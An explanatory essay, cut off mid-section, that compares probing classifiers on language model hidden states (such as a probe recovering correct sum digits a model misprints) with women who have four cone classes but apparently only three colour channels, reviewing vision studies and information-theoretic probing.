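# Does information inside a neural network count as a capability if nothing reads it? Probes compared with four-cone colour vision

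## Cone cells, opponent channels, hidden states and probes

In research on artificial neural networks, a probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of an input from the numbers a network computes while processing it. The probe is not part of the network, and it can recover information that has no visible effect on what the network does. It is unclear whether such information gives the network a capability. Human colour vision offers a comparison. Most people have three types of cone cell, the light-sensitive cells that make colour vision possible, but some women have four. A woman with four may still see colour in only three dimensions, because later stages of her visual system do not compare the fourth signal with the others.

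*Tetrachromacy* (Jordan and Mollon, 2019) describes a test in which an observer sees three lights in succession. Two are a pure yellow at 590 nanometres (nm), and the third, which the observer has to pick out, is a mixture of red light at 670 nm and green light at 546 nm. For anyone with ordinary colour vision, some ratio of red to green, at some intensity of the yellow, makes this impossible. Suppose a woman with a fourth type of cone also reaches a setting where she can only guess. Three of her four cone types respond to light in this part of the spectrum, but the experimenter can adjust only the ratio and the intensity, which is in general too few quantities to make all three types respond equally to the mixture and to the yellow. Her cones therefore respond differently to the two lights although she cannot see the difference, and a physiologist who recorded from her cones one by one could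 tell the lights apart.

The other case is a language model doing addition. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums such as "327+471" and examined the numbers inside the model at the equals sign, just before it printed an answer. On some sums the model printed the wrong hundreds digit, while a probe that took those internal numbers as input gave the right one.

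Judged by performance, the woman has ordinary colour vision and the model cannot do that sum. But she also has an extra colour signal, and the model has the answer inside it, so judging them by their internals gives a different description. Both descriptions are accurate as far as they go, and choosing between them requires some detail about how eyes turn light into colour and how language models turn numbers into words.

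### From light to colour

Each cone contains a pigment that absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others. Mollon (1982), in *Color Vision*, puts the absorption peaks of the three usual pigments at about 420, 530 and 560 nm. Vision scientists call the corresponding cones short-, middle- and long-wavelength (S, M and L) cones. Cones with the same sensitivity curve across wavelengths form a cone class.

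Wavelength affects only the probability that a cone will absorb a given photon. Every absorbed photon has the same effect, so the cone's electrical response depends simply on how many it absorbs per second. This is the principle of univariance. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* gives an example in which three lights excite a receptor equally: one at the wavelength of its peak sensitivity, and two that are twice as intense, at the wavelengths on either side where its sensitivity is half the peak. The receptor's response therefore can't distinguish a change of wavelength from a change of intensity, which makes a single cone class colour-blind. The rods, the receptors for dim light, are also colour-blind because they all share one pigment. Heeger, in *Perception Lecture Notes*, gives this as the reason people see only shades of grey in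 dim light.

To recover information about wavelength, the visual system has to compare the responses of different cone classes. A light that excites L cones much more than M cones must be rich in long wavelengths, whether it is bright or faint. The comparison recovers only some of the information, because an ordinary observer's cones reduce a light's whole spectrum, its energy at every wavelength, to three numbers. Each number is the sum, over all wavelengths, of the light's energy multiplied by the sensitivity of one cone class. Many different spectra produce the same three numbers. Lights that differ physically but that an observer cannot tell apart are called metamers. Heeger's example is sunlight and the light from a television screen. The screen's red, green and blue phosphors emit a quite different spectrum from sunlight, but at the right intensities the two look the same.

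Metamers make it possible to measure colour vision without dissecting the eye. In the classic matching experiment, as Mollon describes it, the observer looks at a small disc with a test light in one half and a mixture of three fixed lights, called primaries, in the other. The observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the two halves look alike. Almost any three primaries will work, as long as no two of them can be mixed to match the third.

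Some algebra explains why the experiment works. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the responses of the L cones to each primary at unit intensity, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the knob settings, and let Lₜ be the L cones' response to the test light. The two halves excite the L cones equally when

L₁x₁ + L₂x₂ + L₃x₃ = Lₜ

and the M and S cones each add an equation of the same form. Three equations in three unknowns have one solution. With two primaries there are more equations than knobs, and most test lights have no match; with four primaries there are infinitely many settings that match. Sometimes the solution for one knob is negative. No one can shine a negative amount of light, so the observer moves that primary across to the test side, which comes to the same thing. Heeger adds that people's settings behave as linear equations require: double the test light and the settings double, add two test lights and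 the settings add.

The dimension of colour vision is the number of adjustable lights that an observer needs to match any test light, which is three for most people. It took some time to establish that this number is a property of the observer. Lee (2008), in *The evolution of concepts of color vision*, recounts that the astronomer Tobias Mayer, who set out a mathematical scheme in 1758 for mixing all colours from three, apparently suspected that light itself came in only three kinds of ray. In 1801 Thomas Young attributed the number to the eye instead, because the spectrum is continuous and the retina has a limited number of receptors to sample it.

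Receptors explain only part of colour vision. In the retina, nerve cells behind the cones combine the signals of different cone classes, and *Plasticity in perception* (Isherwood, Joyce and colleagues, 2020) lists the three usual combinations. The sum L + M underlies sensitivity to luminance. The other two are differences and carry colour: L − M, which varies roughly from reddish to greenish, and S − (L + M), which compares the S cones with the other two classes. A signal that carries such a difference is an opponent channel. The brain's cortex then transforms the signals a good deal further.

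In an ordinary observer, the three combinations keep all the information that matters for colour matching, because we can calculate the three cone responses from them. Half the sum of L + M and L − M is L, half their difference is M, and S then follows from the third signal. A matching experiment on such an observer shows that three primaries are enough, but not whether the cones or the channels set that limit.

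With a fourth cone class, a person can have more cone classes than independent signals after the receptors. If later stages receive only three sums and differences of the four cone responses, lights that affect the cones differently can produce identical signals there. An observer with three such signals needs only three lights for a match (weak tetrachromacy), while one with four independent signals needs four (strong tetrachromacy). Jameson (2007), in *Tetrachromatic Color Vision*, makes the same point about ordinary vision, where three cone classes give a person a three-dimensional colour code only if there is also a code for three signals after the receptors. Models of animal vision often take these later signals for granted. *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances*, for example, follows the usual assumption that an animal with N receptor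 classes has N − 1 opponent channels, which is in doubt for a woman with four cone classes.

### From hidden states to words

A transformer, the common type of language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a running total. The model starts with a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds two more lists to it. The attention block computes the first using information from the current and earlier positions, and the feed-forward block computes the second by transforming the running total at the current position. The running total at a given layer and position is called the hidden state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through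 Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, a single matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one column per token. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by that token's column, number by number, and adds up the products. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, and the model outputs the most likely token or draws one at random according to them.

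A hidden state can affect the printed text only along certain routes. At the last layer and final position, it affects the next token only through the final matrix. Further back, a number in a hidden state matters if the weights of some later layer respond to it, or if it survives in the running total until the end. When the model always prints the top-scoring token, two hidden states may differ in thousands of numbers and still give the same token, because the differences do not change which token scores highest.

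Researchers can examine an intermediate hidden state by applying the model's own final matrix to it directly, skipping the remaining layers. This method is called the logit lens, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes how it produces a series of provisional predictions from layer to layer. The logit lens uses weights the model already has, whereas a probe uses new ones.

The practice is about a decade old. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) finds perhaps the first examples in 2015, in work that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea layer by layer to networks that classify images, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Their linear probe computes

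softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible answer, and b is a list of constants. The outcome is a probability for each answer.

To train such a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the property of interest, and save the hidden state at one chosen layer and position each time. They then adjust W and b to raise the probability the probe assigns to the correct label, while the network's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Finally, researchers test the probe on inputs it did not see in training. This test is essential when a hidden state has thousands of numbers and there are only hundreds of examples, because a probe with so many weights could fit even arbitrary labels.

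For their additions, Sun and colleagues collected 800 sums, balanced between those the model got right and those it got wrong, trained on 70 per cent and tested on the rest. They did this separately for each of the model's 26 layers. They also did it with two sets of labels. One set was the hundreds digit that the model printed, the other the hundreds digit of the true sum. The hidden states were the same in both cases, so the choice of label alone decided what the probe learned to extract. (The probe in question is a classifier with ten possible answers. Sun and colleagues reserve the name "linear probe" for another instrument, which produces one number and rounds it to the nearest digit.)

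Some other probes classify a supplied answer as correct or incorrect, whereas the arithmetic probe has to output the digit itself. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give the model a question and a candidate answer, such as "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" followed by a company's name, and train a probe to predict from the resulting hidden state whether the candidate is correct.

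Researchers keep probes this simple because the prompt "327+471=" already determines the sum, so a sufficiently powerful probe could read off the two numbers and do the addition itself. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. Information is decodable when a stated class of probes can extract it from hidden states better than suitable baselines. A successful probe shows that the information is decodable, but not that the network uses it.

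At the last layer, a linear probe for digits and the model's final matrix are nearly the same kind of object. Each multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights for every candidate digit and compares the totals. They differ in where their weights came from, and in that the model uses the final matrix's totals to choose its output and does not use the probe's. When the probe is right and the model is wrong, the probe's weights would have produced the correct digit from that hidden state, but the model's final matrix had different weights.

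### The comparison as a hypothesis

In the proposed comparison, a cone class corresponds to decodable information: in both, an outside instrument can detect a difference between inputs. An opponent channel corresponds to a readout, which is whatever turns an internal signal into an effect on a given output. In a network, this is the later layers together with the final matrix. The ability to tell two lights apart corresponds to a capability. If the comparison holds, the woman's fourth cone signal has the same status as the model's correct digit, and the question of whether she can see a fourth dimension of colour should get the same answer as the question of whether the model can add.

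There are reasons to doubt the comparison before any experiment. A cone responds to light whether or not anyone has labelled it, while a probe learns its weights from labels that a researcher supplied. The model also gets many other sums right, so it clearly has some readout for hundreds digits, and its failure on one sum may have little in common with a missing opponent channel. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler failure. The prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler, KEY2 to "banana". When the prompt then asks for KEY1, the model may answer "banana". The paper describes the information as "present but not used" and attributes many such errors to a bias towards whatever came last, which would mean that a readout exists but the wrong signal determines the answer.

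The comparison leads to two predictions that researchers can test. Information counts as used here if altering it inside the system changes the system's output in the way the information predicts. A signal that nothing reads should fail this test, so changing it in the cone or the hidden state should not affect behaviour. Adding the missing readout should then produce the ability without any change to the signal.

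## Why four cone types rarely give four-dimensional colour vision

Women with a fourth cone class usually have it because they carry a gene for anomalous trichromacy, a mild colour deficiency that affects about 6 per cent of men. *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (Jordan, Deeb and colleagues, 2010) describes its two forms. Men with deuteranomaly (5 per cent of men) have a pigment close to L in place of the M pigment, and men with protanomaly (1 per cent) have a pigment close to M in place of L. Both groups still have three cone classes and need three lights to match a colour, though their matches differ from other people's. The mother or daughter of such a man can have his unusual cone class as well as the three ordinary ones.

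### How a woman comes to have four cone classes

The genes for the M and L pigments lie next to each other on the X chromosome. As Jordan and Mollon explain in their 2019 review, the two genes are so alike that they sometimes misalign when a pair of chromosomes exchanges segments. An exchange within the misaligned genes produces a hybrid gene, part M and part L, whose pigment typically has its peak sensitivity between the peaks of the other two. In deuteranomaly, the hybrid pigment and the cones that contain it are both called L'.

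A man has one X chromosome, inherited from his mother. If it carries the hybrid gene in place of the M gene, he has S, L' and L cones. A woman has two X chromosomes. One may carry the ordinary L and M genes while the other carries L and the hybrid. Early in embryonic development, each of her cells switches off one of the two chromosomes at random, and its descendants keep the same one off. Cones with the ordinary chromosome active make M or L pigment, and cones with the other active make L' or L. Her retina therefore contains S, M, L' and L cones.

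About 12 per cent of women carry one of the two anomalies. De Vries first raised the possibility of tetrachromacy in 1948, and thought that daughters of anomalous men must be tetrachromatic. To find such women, researchers often look for colour-deficient boys and invite their mothers to take part. A son's X chromosome comes from his mother, so she must have the gene, and his colour vision gives some idea of what her extra cones are like.

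### Four cone signals in three channels

*A Study of Women Heterozygous for Colour Deficiencies* (Jordan and Mollon, 1993) introduced the distinction between weak tetrachromacy, in which four cone types produce only three independent signals later in the visual system, and strong tetrachromacy, in which four cone types produce four independent signals.

A calculation shows how the fourth signal gets lost. Suppose the three channels carry M + L' + L (luminance), L − M (reddish to greenish) and S − (M + L' + L)/3. Lights A and B produce the following cone responses, in arbitrary units.

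| | Light A | Light B |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 10 |
| M | 20 | 21 |
| L' | 20 | 18 |
| L | 20 | 21 |
| M + L' + L | 60 | 60 |
| L − M | 0 | 0 |
| S − (M + L' + L)/3 | −10 | −10 |
| L' − (M + L)/2 | 0 | −3 |

Three of the four cone classes respond differently to A and B, yet all three channels have the same values for both. Nothing after the channels can distinguish the lights, so they are metamers for this observer. The last row shows a comparison her visual system does not make. If it did, a fourth channel would have the value 0 for one light and −3 for the other, and she could tell them apart.

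The numbers 21, 18 and 21 are one example of a general pattern. For any light, adding the same amount to M and L and subtracting twice that amount from L' leaves the three channels unchanged. A different set of three channels would miss other changes, because there is always at least one way to change four numbers without changing three weighted sums of them. With the fourth channel, any change in the cone responses changes at least one channel, because the four responses can be calculated from the four channel values. If T is the luminance channel and Q the new comparison, L' is (T + 2Q)/3, which gives 20 for light A and 18 for light B. The remaining responses follow by subtraction.

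By the same arithmetic, a weak tetrachromat needs only three adjustable lights to make a match, because she has to equate three channel values where an ordinary observer equates three cone responses. Her cones still respond differently to the two fields after she has matched them.

Real channels are more complicated than these. Their weights depend on how many cones of each class a person has, L' may feed into the reddish-greenish channel as well as the luminance channel, and nerve cells do not add and subtract exactly. These complications change which lights are metamers for a particular woman, but the counting argument still holds if she has only three channels.

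### Matches that a coloured background upsets

Weak tetrachromacy would be hard to detect if cones responded in strict proportion to light. A weak tetrachromat's matches would then be additive, as ordinary colour matches are. If two lights matched at the channels, adding the same light to both would preserve the match, because it would raise each channel by the same amount on both sides.

Cones, however, adapt. A coloured background reduces the sensitivity of the cone classes that respond to it most, and this happens before the channels combine their signals. Suppose a red background halves the response of the L cones and leaves the others unchanged, although in reality L' cones would lose sensitivity too. The background itself adds equally to both sides, so its contribution cancels. The responses of M, L' and L to light A become 20, 20 and 10, and to light B 21, 18 and 10.5. The luminance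 channel is now 50 for A and 49.5 for B, and L − M is −10 and −10.5, so the lights no longer match. Two lights that match for someone with three cone classes would still match after this change, because they excite each of her classes equally, and halving equal responses leaves them equal.

In *Four cone pigments in women heterozygous for color deficiency*, Nagy, MacLeod and colleagues (1981) looked for this failure in 19 men and 21 women. Nearly all the women came from families with some colour deficiency. The observers matched a yellow light of 588 nm with a mixture of red and green, first with no background, then with a blue or a red one over both halves of the field. A bright flash beforehand kept the rods from contributing. For all the men and 17 of the women, at least some of the original matches still held when a background was added. For the other four women, there was at least one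 background with which none of the original matches held.

The four women must have had more than three kinds of cone, or matching lights would have stayed matched. But all four could make the original match by adjusting only a red-green ratio and the brightness of the yellow, so Nagy and colleagues concluded that their cones fed only three channels. A weak tetrachromat's L' cones therefore do affect what she sees, since they contribute to her channels and can upset her matches. The cones are connected, but she lacks a signal that would let later stages separate their contribution from the rest.

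Eleven of the women whose colour matches held had colour-deficient fathers, so they should have been carriers too. Nagy and colleagues suggest that many of these fathers had more severe deficiencies. A man who lacks the M or L pigment altogether has no unusual pigment to pass on, so his daughter gets no fourth cone class. Of 26 colour-deficient men who answered the same advertisement, only four had the mild form, probably because men with mild deficiencies are less likely to know they have them.

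### Testing carriers for a fourth dimension

Testing for strong tetrachromacy requires a task that an observer with three channels must fail. Jordan and Mollon's 1993 study compared 31 carriers of various colour deficiencies with 12 other women. Fourteen of the carriers were candidates for strong tetrachromacy because they had sons with the mild anomalies. In one task, the women tried to match a yellow light of 590 nm with a mixture of red (690 nm) and green (546 nm) over a large field. Eight of the 14 said that no mixture matched, and nobody else in the study had this difficulty. They described a difference in hue, and one called the mixture "simply the wrong kind of orange." If their retinas had been a coarse patchwork of normal and anomalous areas, the field might have looked blotchy instead.

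These refusals are suggestive, but an observer who refuses a match may just have stricter standards. Jordan and Mollon therefore used a second task that made a more specific prediction. One field contained a mixture of green and orange light (546 and 600 nm) and the other a mixture of yellow and red (570 and 690 nm). The woman could change the ratio within each mixture, while a computer held both fields at the same luminance. S cones hardly respond to any of these wavelengths, so an ordinary observer has only one colour quantity to equate, the balance between L and M. Because she can adjust two ratios, she can find matches all along a line of settings. An observer with a further independent signal must equate two quantities, and should keep returning to the same pair of settings.

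Most carriers of the mild anomalies behaved like the ordinary observers, including most of those who had refused the earlier match. Only one of the 14, cDA7, clearly made a unique match. Another, cDA1, also produced a tight cluster, but she completed three settings where the others made seven. cDA7's results are puzzling because a strong tetrachromat should have refused the large-field match with yellow, and she did not. Her unique match also lay some way from the line of ordinary matches. If one of her channels had been the usual comparison of L with M, ordinary observers should have accepted her match too, so she was not simply using the ordinary signals plus another.

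Jordan and colleagues returned to the problem with the test described earlier, in which the observer has to pick out a red-green mixture from two flashes of pure yellow. The observer's standards matter less in this test. Each light lasted 150 milliseconds. After practice, the observer went through all 90 combinations of ten red-green ratios and nine luminances of the pure light three times, in random order. Moving visual noise covered the edge of the disc, where colour fringes from the eye's optics might have given the mixture away, and white noise in headphones masked the sound of the shutters.

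Eighteen carriers of deuteranomaly, seven carriers of protanomaly and 22 other people took the test. All but one of them had a region of the grid where they slowed down and made mistakes. The exception was cDa29, a carrier of deuteranomaly, who made no errors at any ratio. She was also faster than everyone else, her response times were roughly even across the whole grid, and she did as well again two months later. (The figure of one in 24 in the paper's abstract counts all the carriers of deuteranomaly in the study, six of whom did not take this test.)

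cDa29 could have succeeded without a fourth dimension if her retina were a patchwork. Near the settings that match for normal cones she could have relied on a patch of anomalous retina, and near the settings that match for anomalous cones on a normal patch, without ever comparing all four signals in one place. Jordan and colleagues asked her whether the disc looked patchy, and she said that it did not. They also think that rods, S cones and the yellow pigment over the centre of the retina contributed very little at these wavelengths, and the other observers would have had the same cues. Still, the test covers only the part of the spectrum between green and red. It shows that two adjustable quantities are not enough for her there, where they are enough for other people.

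### Ratings of painted discs

The same study included a test with surfaces instead of lights. The experimenters painted 15 discs, some with mixtures of cobalt blue and cadmium yellow and the rest with mixtures of ultramarine and yellow oxide. They chose pairs, one disc from each set, that they calculated would be metamers for a normal observer under an amber lamp but look different to a deuteranomalous man, who compares L with L'. Each participant rated the dissimilarity of every pair of discs from 0 to 10. The experimenters then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical procedure, to map the discs so that those a person had rated more dissimilar lay farther apart.

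An ordinary observer's map should show the two sets of discs intermingled along a single line. None of the 16 control participants had a second dimension, but six of ten deuteranomalous sons and four of the nine carriers tested did. One of these carriers, cDa29, had a map that separated the two sets of discs. The maps of her two deuteranomalous sons also separated them, but her normal son's did not. The second dimension of her map had a correlation of 0.83 with the predicted L' signal. For the other three carriers, cDa14, cDa20 and cDa50, the correlations were between 0.64 and 0.71. Jordan and colleagues did not correct for calculating many correlations, and acknowledge that a stricter criterion would leave fewer carriers with the extra dimension.

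These three women nevertheless failed the test with three lights, each making errors in a region of the grid. A weak or intermittent fourth signal might be enough for the disc test but not for the test with three lights. But the disc test is also weaker evidence of a fourth dimension, since the six sons passed it with only three cone classes. It detects sensitivity to a difference that normal observers miss, and a carrier with three channels could have that sensitivity if one of them mixed L' with L. She would still confuse some lights in the other test. Only cDa29's combination of results is hard to explain with three channels.

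The researchers also sequenced the participants' pigment genes from saliva to estimate where each woman's pigments peaked, and so how far L' was from L. This distance is only loosely related to performance, as four of the carriers show.

| Carrier | Distance from L' to L | Picks out the mixture at every setting | Extra dimension in disc ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDa29 | 12 nm | yes | yes |
| cDa50 | 12 nm | no | yes |
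| cDa15 | 11 nm | no | no |
| cDa20 | 4 nm | no | yes |

For cDa29, the estimated peaks are about 530 nm for M, 545 nm for L' and 557 nm for L, so her L' peak is almost midway between the other two. With an alternative set of laboratory measurements, all three peaks shift by several nanometres, but L' and L are still 12 nm apart.

### Jameson's case for more tetrachromats

Kimberly Jameson, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, believes that such tests miss people with four-dimensional colour vision. In her encyclopedia entry, she argues that viewing small lights with one eye against a dark surround restricts what an observer can experience, and that richer scenes viewed with both eyes are more likely to reveal a fourth dimension. She also suggests that the three-channel limit may be a cautious theoretical assumption rather than a fact about the brain.

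She and her colleagues have concentrated on a much more common genetic variation. At site 180 in the L pigment gene, some people have the amino acid serine and others alanine, which moves the pigment's peak by 4 or 5 nm. A woman with one version on each X chromosome could have two slightly different kinds of L cone. Jordan and Mollon calculate from the frequencies of the two versions that about 47 per cent of Caucasian women carry both, so tetrachromacy would be very common if this difference were enough to produce it.

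In the main experiment, observers looked at a projected spectrum and drew lines between the colour bands they saw. The 23 carriers of both versions marked 10 bands on average, against 7.6 for other women and 7.3 for men. In *Re-assessing Perceptual Diagnostics for Observers with Diverse Retinal Photopigment Genotypes*, Jameson, Bimler and Wasserman list individual women's counts, which ranged from 6 to 16.5 bands for those with two versions of the L or M gene at this site and from 6 to 12.5 for those without. The averages differ, but the ranges overlap, so a woman's count is weak evidence of which group she belongs to.

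Jordan and Mollon have several objections to the experiment. The bands of a projected spectrum differ in brightness as well as colour, and carriers' sensitivity to brightness across the spectrum can differ from other people's. The lines also affect how many bands people see. In another group's experiment with the same method, people with ordinary colour vision went from about 7 bands to between 25 and 30 as lines were added to the spectrum. And the carriers who drew the most lines saw a shorter spectrum than the other participants, which is odd if they had richer colour vision. A more basic problem is that a band count does not measure dimension. Someone who needs only three lights for a match might still divide the spectrum finely, because she discriminates colours well or draws lines readily.

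Jameson's group also studied women painters with the relevant genes. One of them, CA, adjusted colours on a monitor to look as bright as a grey, and her settings for some colours differed from other observers' settings. Her pictures also use colour differently from those of a painter with ordinary genes. Jordan and Mollon point out that an ordinary monitor cannot test for tetrachromacy, because it has only three primaries to vary and so cannot produce arbitrary differences among four cone classes. They also doubt that a painter could convey an extra dimension of colour to people who lack it.

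A woman's genes are uncertain evidence even of which cones she has. Jameson and colleagues explain that both versions of a pigment gene may lie on the same X chromosome, where perhaps only one of them is active. A woman can therefore have the genes for four pigments but only three classes of cone. They add that their laboratory method may mistake a hybrid gene for an ordinary variant.

It is easier to criticise the band counts than to dismiss Jameson's complaint about the viewing conditions. If an observer cannot pick out the mixture at some setting, this shows only that two particular lights are metamers for her when flashed briefly on a small disc. She might do better with large, steady surfaces, and the results of the three carriers who passed only the disc test are consistent with this. More recently, Jameson has placed more emphasis on experience. In Popular Mechanics' *You may have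 a superpower that lets you see an invisible world* (2025), she suggests that tetrachromacy might develop in women who find the extra signal relevant to their lives and have nurtured it.

### Why most carriers lack the fourth dimension

One possibility is that the fourth cone class is usually too similar to the others to be much use. If the L' and L curves nearly coincide, the two classes respond almost equally to every light, and the small difference between them is lost in noise. Women with widely spaced pigments are rare. Jordan and Mollon estimate from British census figures that only about 48,600 of 3.9 million carriers of hybrid genes (little more than 1 per cent) have the best spacing, 12 nm. Such women are probably even rarer in experiments that recruit women through their colour-deficient sons, because their sons may see colours so well that nobody suspects a deficiency.

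Even a well-spaced fourth cone may bring only a narrow benefit. *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance* (2016) models an observer with a fourth cone like cDa29's. In the model, the extra cone barely improves her ability to tell neighbouring pure wavelengths apart, because the M and L curves already overlap so much in that region. Any advantage would be in telling mixtures apart. Pigment spacing also cannot be the whole explanation, because cDa15, with 11 nm spacing, passed neither test, and cDa50, with the same 12 nm spacing as cDa29, failed the test with lights.

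The numbers of each kind of cone may also matter. An earlier brightness test suggested that cDa29's retina has unusually many cones sensitive to long wavelengths. With few M cones, her ordinary L − M signal may be weak. Jordan and colleagues think that in other carriers a much stronger L − M signal may mask the one from L'. They also mention pigment density. A cone with less pigment has a narrower sensitivity curve, so two cones whose peaks are close together can still respond differently if one contains more pigment. cDa29's L gene has an unusual amino acid that could conceivably have such an effect. These explanations are all based on one woman and were proposed after her results were known.

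The remaining explanation, on which the comparison with neural networks depends, is that most carriers have no channel for the fourth signal. This view is common. According to the review *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, for example, the likely reason is that the cortex does not wire the extra cone signal into an opponent dimension. A special pathway for L' is unlikely to have evolved for the benefit of a few women, but the retina may not need one.

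Midget ganglion cells carry the reddish-greenish signal from the retina towards the brain. Near the centre of gaze, each cell takes excitation from a single cone and subtracts the activity of the cones around it. Jordan and colleagues suppose that these surrounding cones are a random mixture of all the non-S classes. If so, the type of the central cone alone determines which comparison the cell makes, and a cell with an L' cone at its centre automatically compares L' with that mixture.

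If M, L' and L cones are equally common in the surround, the surround averages 20 for both lights in the table. A cell centred on an L' cone then reads 20 − 20 = 0 for light A and 18 − 20 = −2 for light B. Its signal is L' − (M + L' + L)/3, which is two thirds of the missing comparison, L' − (M + L)/2. Producing this signal requires no new wiring. Cells centred on M or L cones read 0 for light A and +1 for light B. If the cortex averages the three kinds of cell together, their responses to light B (+1, −2 and +1) cancel, and the difference between the lights is lost. To keep that difference, the cortex must treat the cells centred on L' cones as a separate group.

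Jordan and Mollon (1993) argue that the cortex could do this by finding inputs whose activity rises and falls together. They add that if only a tiny minority of carriers turn out to be tetrachromatic, the task may be to explain why the rest are not, especially since female monkeys that gain a third cone class this way do see an extra dimension of colour. The argument depends on the surround mixing cone types. Some researchers report that midget cells draw on L and M cones more selectively, and Benson, Manning and Brainard (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*, describe the question as unsettled.

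Researchers also disagree about whether everyday scenes contain enough information for the cortex to group the extra cones as a separate class. A simulation by Wachtler and colleagues found that the scenes do not. Benson and colleagues later simulated the responses of a patch of retina to natural images and had an algorithm sort the cones using only the correlations between them. With an extra cone class at 545 nm, the algorithm correctly detected four classes. It identified all the L and M cones but only 84 per cent of the extra ones. The three long-wavelength classes were equally common in this retina, which may have made the sorting easier. Benson and colleagues suggest that imperfect sorting is one reason why so few carriers are tetrachromatic.

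Kotani and Ng (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, simulated a cortex that learns to predict how the eye's signals will change as the eye moves, then tested it on simulated colour matches. With a fourth cone at 545 nm, the cortex did not acquire four-dimensional colour vision from photographs of everyday scenes. It did so only when they added artificial colours in which each cone class could take any value independently of the others. With a fourth cone at 506 nm, like one found in pigeons, the photographs were enough. On this account, both the pigment and the surroundings matter, because in ordinary scenes the signals from human L' cones can almost always be predicted from those of the M and L cones.

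Neither simulation shows what happens in a carrier's brain, and the tests on carriers did not include recordings from their nerve cells. A woman who cannot distinguish two lights may have no fourth channel, or one whose signal is too faint or too heavily masked to guide her answer. Weakening the L − M signal should allow her to tell the lights apart if a strong L − M signal is hiding the fourth one, but it should make no difference if her cortex has never separated the L' cells from their neighbours.

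## What a successful probe shows

Researchers must guess at the signals in a colour-deficiency carrier's brain from her answers, but they can record every number inside a language model. It is still hard to know what to conclude when a probe predicts something from those numbers. Information is defined as decodable only if a probe from a limited class can predict it better than a baseline. Without those two conditions, almost any fact about the input would count as decodable.

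### The input already contains the answer

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a property T takes each value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 3.32 bits for a digit that is equally likely to be any of the ten. Let R be a hidden state, and H(T | R) the average uncertainty about T that remains once R is known. The mutual information between them is the reduction in uncertainty:

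I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A network computes a representation R from its input X by a fixed rule, so R cannot contain more information about a target T than X does. This is the data-processing inequality, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X). For example, no layer can hold more information about the hundreds digit of "327+471" than the prompt does, however much arithmetic the network performs.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if a network never gives two sentences the same hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly the same information as the sentence, about grammar or anything else. This is because someone could in principle work back from the hidden states to the sentence. They assumed that BERT, an early transformer from Google, never gives two sentences the same hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues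 (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for transformers that generate text, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the final position, with probability one over the random starting weights. They also compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer.

Their algorithm recovers a prompt by trying one token after another at each position until the hidden state matches the recorded one. On GPT-2 Small it recovered every token of 100 prompts. But it needs the hidden states at all positions, and the proof does not provide an efficient method that uses only the last one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation, since a single correct answer always exists. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also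 finds no two prompts with the same state, but reports that the separation between states can shrink substantially as contexts get longer.

The proof covers networks with random weights as well as trained ones. So the last hidden state of an untrained transformer also determines the prompt, and therefore the hundreds digit, although nobody would say that such a network can add. If mutual information were the test of a capability, every transformer would count as capable of any task whose answer follows from its input.

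Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless defend mutual information as the quantity that probes estimate. A probe's cross-entropy, its average error in bits, can never be lower than H(T | R), the uncertainty about the label T that remains when the representation R is known. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They conclude that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train, and that there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the answer in the hidden state. But they accept that a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about the network.

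In their experiment, English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A strong probe on BERT's hidden states leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and one on fastText, a fixed list of word embeddings that ignores context, leaves 0.39. BERT's advantage is 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the total. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. BERT's hidden states determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information about the tag as fastText's embeddings do, but the probes had too little data to recover all of it. So even an experiment designed to measure total information partly measured how easily a probe could extract it.

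### Usable information

Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, illustrates ease of extraction with imaginary boxes that receive very hard logic puzzles. One box prints the solution in a simple code, with "blep" for true and "fren" for false, or the other way round. Another prints a serial number unique to each puzzle. Both outputs determine the solution, so they have the same mutual information with it. But anyone who works out the code can read the solutions from the first box, while someone given the serial number still has to solve the puzzle.

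Usable information, or V-information, captures this difference. Hewitt credits the idea to Xu and colleagues (2020). The researcher first chooses a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. Each predictor f takes a hidden state and assigns a probability to every possible value of T. Then

H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(R)[T] that any f in V achieves

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

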